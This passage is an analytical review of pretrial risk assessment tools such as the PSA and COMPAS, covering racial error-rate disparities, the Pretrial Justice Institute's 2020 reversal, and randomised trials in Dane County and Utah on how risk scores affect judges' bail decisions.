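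The tool ranked people about equally well in each group, with an AUC of 0.72 for Black defendants, 0.74 for Hispanic defendants and 0.72 for white defendants. Its error rates differed much more. Picard and colleagues considered a hypothetical court that jailed everyone in the top two of the tool's five risk levels. Among people whom police did not rearrest, that court would have jailed 23% of Black defendants, 17% of Hispanic defendants and 10% of white defendants.

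### How equal accuracy produces unequal errors

The errors differ because the groups' rearrest rates differ. Over two years, police rearrested 43% of the Black defendants, 34% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the white defendants. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows the effect. In both groups, police rearrest 70% of the people the tool labels high-risk and 30% of those it labels low-risk.

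| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk and rearrested | 35 | 14 |
| Labelled low-risk | 50 | 80 |
| Low-risk and rearrested | 15 | 24 |
| Correct labels | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False positives among people not rearrested | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

Each label carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups, and the tool is right equally often. But people in group A who are not rearrested are three times as likely to have been labelled high-risk as those in group B. The tool labels more of group A high-risk, so more of its mistakes there are false positives. In group B most of its mistakes are false negatives, and it gives a low-risk label to 24 of the 38 people who are rearrested.

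ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS had argued over the same pattern in 2016. ProPublica reported that, among people who were not charged with a new crime, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The company replied that the tool was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, a tool cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once when base rates differ between groups, except in highly unusual circumstances.

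A court could equalise the false positives by setting a different threshold for each race. Picard and colleagues rejected this as impractical and probably unconstitutional, since it would treat people with the same record differently because of their race.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the tools are unbiased, because it doesn't account for bias in the rearrest rates themselves. If police are quicker to arrest people in group A, some of the 35 people in that group who were correctly labeled high-risk were rearrested only because of that difference in policing.

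Most validation studies compare how well a tool predicts in each racial group, rather than how often it produces false positives in each. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six tools and found that accuracy was generally similar across racial groups where the data allowed a comparison. In three comparisons it was notably lower for defendants of colour, though still "fair to good". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cautioned that other measures of fairness, such as error rates, might have led to a different conclusion.

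In *Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele and Baumgartner (2021) examined the PSA's error rates, using five measures and 164,597 Kentucky cases involving Black and white defendants. But they tested the score for new arrests of any kind, not the violence flag on which the op-ed based its case.

### Who would go to jail under each policy

Picard and colleagues also compared several ways of using their tool with what New York's judges had done. The table gives the share of each group that would have been in jail.

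| Policy | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Jail everyone in the top two risk levels | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Jail only the top risk level | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Jail the top two levels, but only for violent felony or domestic violence charges | 13% | 14% | 13% |

With the lower threshold, the tool would have jailed more Black defendants and fewer white defendants than the judges did. With the higher threshold, it would have jailed fewer people of every race, but white defendants would have benefited most. Judges jailed Black defendants at 1.4 times the white rate, and under this policy the ratio would have been 2.2. Whether this is progress on race depends on whether keeping thousands of Black people out of jail matters more than the wider relative gap.

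The last policy almost eliminates the gap, and it led Picard and colleagues to recommend that courts keep risk assessments but detain only defendants facing serious charges. However, the error rates they published for it cannot be right. They reported that it would wrongly jail 14% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. Jailing everyone in the top two risk levels would have wrongly jailed only 10% of them, and the last policy jails only some of those same people, so its rate cannot be higher. Someone should check the calculation before a court relies on it.

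### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

The Pretrial Justice Institute had spent years urging courts to adopt risk assessments and give up money bail, but on 7 February 2020 it withdrew its support for the tools. "We were wrong", it wrote of its earlier advice. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) gave race as the main reason, arguing that the tools are derived from data "reflecting structural racism and institutional inequity" and that using such data deepens the inequity. The institute had always opposed using the tools to decide whom to detain, and now it also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

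The institute's evidence was thin. It reported that some places with the tools had released many more people, that many others had not, and that racial disparities persisted in both. This shows that the tools had not eliminated the disparities, but it doesn't show that the tools had caused or worsened them.

The institute set out its case more fully that November in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. By then it was also arguing, as the op-ed had, that the tools cannot reliably predict violence. It wrote that the tools add a "veneer of scientific objectivity" to weak guesses, a phrase also used in the op-ed. But the paper's 33 endnotes cite neither the op-ed nor the statement, and the phrase is common enough that two groups of writers could have chosen it independently. The institute also said that the objections it had failed to heed were raised about three years before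 its reversal, well before the op-ed. So there is no good evidence that the op-ed changed the institute's mind.

The November paper used the New York simulation selectively. It quoted the false positive rates of 23%, 17% and 10% in its section on violent crime, although Picard and colleagues had predicted arrests of any kind. It also left out their conclusion that racial disparities were no reason to abandon risk assessment.

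A group of criminologists and law professors led by Austin, Desmarais and Monahan challenged the paper in an open letter, arguing that the tools "can support the effectiveness of other reform efforts", according to the University of Virginia. Nineteen other scholars endorsed the letter, including Garrett, Rudin and Sandra Mayson, whose article "Bias In, Bias Out" the institute had cited for its argument about race. Mayson's endorsement shows that a scholar can accept that the data are biased and still think courts are better off with the tools.

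In the article that grew out of the letter, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin agreed with the institute that courts should detain very few people and help the rest return to court. They also accepted that courts should stop using the tools if there was proof of serious bias that nobody could fix. But they argued that anyone who blames the tools for racial disparities in jail must compare decisions made with a score against decisions made without one, which the institute had not done.

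## Do the scores lead judges to jail more people?

Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle wrote in the op-ed that labels without probabilities "could easily" lead judges to overestimate pretrial violence and detain "far more people than is justified". This kind of comparison can test that prediction. The researchers' statement makes the same prediction without the word "far".

### Why a judge might misread a label

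The authors' interviews with judges are evidence that judges fear releasing the wrong person, but they don't show how judges react to a score. On that question, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* cites a 2018 experiment by Krauss, Cook and Klapatch, in which participants guessed how often people with a given risk label reoffend. For people labelled "moderate-high", participants guessed more than double the true rate.

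The experiment concerned decisions about sexually violent predators, which are very different from bail decisions, and the PSA has no "moderate-high" category for violence. But the PSA's yes-or-no flag gives a judge even less information than a graded label, so a similar mistake is plausible.

Printing a percentage might not prevent misunderstanding. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, a study of tools for assessing sexual offenders, notes that professionals vary widely in how they interpret the same label, and that people also misunderstand recidivism rates and other numerical measures of risk.

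### From a score to a recommendation

Judges usually see the scores with a recommendation from the local release conditions matrix. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reproduces New Jersey's matrix, a grid with the score for missing court on one side and the score for new arrests on the other. Each cell holds a recommendation, from release on a promise to return, through several levels of monitoring, to the most restrictive options. The violence flag or the charge can override that recommendation. For a murder charge, New Jersey's instructions recommend against release regardless of the scores.

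Matrices differ even within a state. Utah State Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County* lists customised matrices for Davis and Weber counties, for example, while Morgan County uses the state's standard one. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in neighbouring counties. A matrix's recommendations can also be stricter or more lenient than the decisions judges would make without them.

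### Kentucky's judges override the tool

Kentucky's experience suggested that judges might ignore the scores rather than overreact to them. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, as summarised by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, found that releases without a financial condition rose by 13% when the state moved from money bail towards decisions based on risk assessment. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and by the end of the study the rate was almost back to its original level.

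Stevenson's explanation was that judges had overridden the tool. Slobogin points out in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that Kentucky's Supreme Court had expressly told judges that its guidelines did not limit their discretion. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effect of a tool depends crucially on how judges use it. The American Constitution Society published their study, and its summary, *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), blamed the way both states select judges, which rewards those who appear tough on crime.

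That is close to the op-ed's account of fearful judges. But Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle expected alarming scores to make judges harsher, while in Kentucky fear seems to have made judges disregard reassuring scores.

One finding from Kentucky supports the op-ed's worry about vague labels. The Intercept described a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges had taken "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. That explanation is an inference, since the study measured only the judges' decisions, but a label without a number leaves room for such a reading.

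Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk predictions in 2011, two years before the state began using the PSA, so its record is evidence about risk scores in general. The effect of the scores also can't be separated from that of the wider turn against money bail. Most before-and-after comparisons have the same problem. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that after adopting the PSA, release rates rose by 38% in Yakima County, Washington, and fell from 86% to 80% in Lucas County, Ohio. But Yakima also replaced much of its money bail, and Lucas began booking fewer people into jail, which probably left a group with more serious charges.

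In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, release conditions changed most at the first hearing before a magistrate, when no PSA report was yet available. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* therefore accepts that the scores had at most a small effect, and credits a change in the court's culture.

### Two randomised trials

To isolate the effect of the scores, a court has to choose at random which cases judges see them in. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab arranged this in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the matrix's recommendation and the supporting criminal history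 in even-numbered cases, and no printout in odd-numbered ones. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing up front.

The early data cover 1,891 cases. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people (about 75%) without the printout and to 705 of 948 (about 74%) with it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, looked at the same cases more closely. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 70% of the time even when the judge could not see it. Seeing it raised the match rate to about 76%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed because some people got a more lenient decision and others a harsher one.

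They also asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the printout. A mistake meant requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who then caused trouble. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because people were assigned to the two groups at random, about the same share of each group would have behaved well on one. If the judge gave signature bonds to fewer such people in one group, more of them must have received cash bail needlessly. Using this method, they found that the printout made no significant difference to the error rate.

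In the cases without a printout, the matrix recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the matrix's recommendations would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, on both missed court dates and violent arrests.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's later results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% got signature bonds when the judge saw the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less. This is the best evidence that a high score can make a judge harsher, as Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle feared. But the printout had no significant effect on the number of days people spent in jail, new arrests, violent arrests, missed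 court dates or racial disparities.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a different result. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed the first arrest of each of 9,855 people during the study. Utah's judges made this decision without a hearing, from a file containing the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, the file also contained the PSA report.

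Judges required no cash bail in 18.3% of cases without the report and 23.6% with it. By a standard calculation, the increase is between about 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table compares the two trials, using percentages worked out from the published counts and shares.

| Share of people released without cash bail | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
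| Dane County, matrix recommended release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, matrix recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Dane County, everyone | 75% | 74% |
| Utah, matrix recommended release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, matrix recommended something stricter | 15% | 16% |
| Utah, everyone | 18% | 24% |

The effect of a score evidently depends on how strict the judges already are. Dane County's judge was more lenient than the matrix, so its advice pushed the judge towards cash bail for some people. Utah's judges were much harsher than their matrix. Without the report, they demanded cash from four out of five people whom the matrix would have released without cash bail, so the advice could make them much more lenient. Utah's judges also did not become harsher towards the people for whom the matrix recommended something stricter than release, although the op-ed's prediction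 implies that they should have.

The extra releases in Utah do not seem to have reduced public safety much. Combining the published rates gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16% without the report and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

Some of the Utah effect may have come from the criminal history in the report rather than from the scores. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way to set a suspect's* (2018) quoted the state court administrator, Rick Schwermer, welcoming better access to that history. A decision not to require cash also doesn't guarantee release, since immigration officials or another court may want the person held.

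### The effect of the violence flag

The op-ed's argument depended on the violence flag, but neither trial isolates the flag's effect. Judges saw the flag, the two scores, the recommendation and the criminal history together. The flag could have led them to jail more people while low scores for missing court led them to jail fewer, and the totals would not show either effect. The trials also didn't measure how likely judges thought violence was. A direct test would show all judges the flag, add the actual likelihood of violence as a percentage in a random half of cases, and compare the judges' estimates and decisions between the two halves.

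Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise another difficulty with the Dane County study, in which only one judge took part and saw the scores in half the cases. Because people like to be consistent, that judge might have stuck to familiar habits in all the cases, and might pay more attention to the scores if they came with every case. Or a judge who kept seeing false alarms might learn to ignore the scores. The effect of a permanent system could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the trial.

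### Should judges have to follow the tool?

Defenders of risk assessment tend to blame disappointing results on judges. Desmarais and colleagues wrote in their 2021 article that jail populations often don't fall because many judges are unwilling to release people, whatever their score. They cited studies in which detention fell when judges did use the scores. In Law360, Desmarais and colleagues had also pointed to evidence that judges are more comfortable releasing low-risk people when treatment services are available. If so, the community investment that Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle wanted might make the scores more effective.

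*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who usually accept a tool's advice to release people with judges who seldom do. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, partly because the groups were defined by how often judges followed advice to release. The recidivism rate, which is more informative, was the same for defendants assigned to either group. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the advice more often.

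Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who endorsed the 2020 open letter in defence of the tools, would take most of the choice away from judges. Except in unusual circumstances, he would allow detention only when a well-validated tool rates someone as a high risk for flight or crime. He cites a study of Cook County, Illinois, in which the PSA rated 7% of people as high-risk for missing court and 8% for violent crime. If courts could detain only people in those groups, most people now in jail would be released. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin do not go that far, and say that a tool should never be the sole basis for a decision.

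Slobogin's case for a high threshold creates a problem for his proposal. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, which judges on average equate with about 45% certainty, and he argues that prolonged detention should require something close to that. The highest rate of violence in any reported group of PSA-flagged people is 11%. For broader outcomes, he cites research from New Mexico suggesting that 71% of detentions would be mistakes even if a court detained only people with the top score. His standard would therefore let courts detain almost nobody on the basis of the PSA. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle might welcome that result, though they reached it by arguing against the tool.

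The Dane County trial also shows the risk of making recommendations binding without checking them first. The matrix there recommended cash bail for more than a third of people. Requiring judges to follow it would have been very different from Slobogin's rule, which would expose only a small high-risk group to detention.

### Predicting what judges will do

The argument for judicial discretion is that judges can respond to details missing from a score. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Rudin and Garrett, examined whether magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decide this way. They analysed court records of 22,361 bail decisions made by 21 magistrates from 2020 to 2025. In each case, the magistrate either released someone on a personal bond, which needs no up-front payment, or required a secured bond.

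When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The matches relied on recorded facts, so some of the disagreement may reflect what magistrates heard at the hearing. But the gap between 76% and 55% suggests that a defendant's liberty depends a good deal on which magistrate hears the case.

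Simple sets of rules based on facts such as age and earlier warrants reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the magistrates. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers first removed cases that none of their good models could explain. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so guessing "refused" every time would do well too. Manchanda and colleagues want courts to use the patterns for training and guidelines, not to replace magistrates.

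Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle had already tried to predict the behaviour of judges. *Studying Up* (2020), which they wrote with JB Rubinovitz, describes a model that estimated how likely a judge was to violate the Constitution by setting bail that a defendant could not afford, without due process. The model copied the form of a pretrial tool but gave the risk score to judges instead of defendants, and it was meant to provoke. Quartz reported that the researchers wanted to study the use of AI "on the powerful rather than the powerless". Judges who dislike a label based on what other judges have done have some idea of how a defendant might feel about the PSA's violence flag. The model is not evidence about how judges use the PSA, but it does show that choosing whose behaviour to predict is a political decision.

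### Changing what judges see

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research addresses part of the op-ed's complaint in its 2021 guidance. It recommends expressing scores as a likelihood of success rather than failure, so a judge would read that a person will probably return to court instead of seeing a risk score of 4. It also says that a matrix should never recommend detention or money bail, and should suggest the least restrictive conditions that will help the person succeed.

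Courts can ignore these recommendations, but the yes-or-no violence flag is compulsory. The advice therefore helps least with the flag, the result that worried Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle most. Practice has also moved far from the advice, since the matrix in Dane County's trial recommended cash bail and New Jersey's published grid could recommend no release.

Adding information to the report will not necessarily change judges' decisions either. Yacoby and colleagues gave eight sitting judges imaginary cases with PSA reports. To help the judges see how sensitive the tool was, the researchers showed them how its recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood the difference, they ignored the hypothetical facts, saying that their job was to decide about the person in front of them.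 Eight judges is a small sample, but all of them already used the PSA at work.

### Would bail make a difference?

Even a judge who interprets a risk score correctly may not know what to do with it. *Triage Score* argues that risk scores estimate what will happen if the court does not intervene, while a judge needs to know what an intervention would change. Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the first person's chance to 10% and leave the second person's at 30%. They have the same risk score, but bail would prevent crime only in the first case. Bail might even increase a third person's risk, perhaps because a week in jail would make him lose his job.

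A triage score would compare the likely results of each option and count the harm of imposing bail needlessly. Barabas and Dinakar made a similar complaint in 2018, when they urged courts to study interventions instead of predictions. Imai and colleagues provide a mathematical framework for such a score, but they have not built one that a court could use. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so researchers would have to estimate the difference from groups of similar people. A court would also have to decide how many needless bail orders it would accept to prevent one arrest.

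The Dane County researchers, Danser and colleagues, made a rough estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would miss court or commit a new offence on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For the other 95%, the choice affected whether they had to find the money, and sometimes whether they stayed in jail, but not whether they came back to court or committed a crime.
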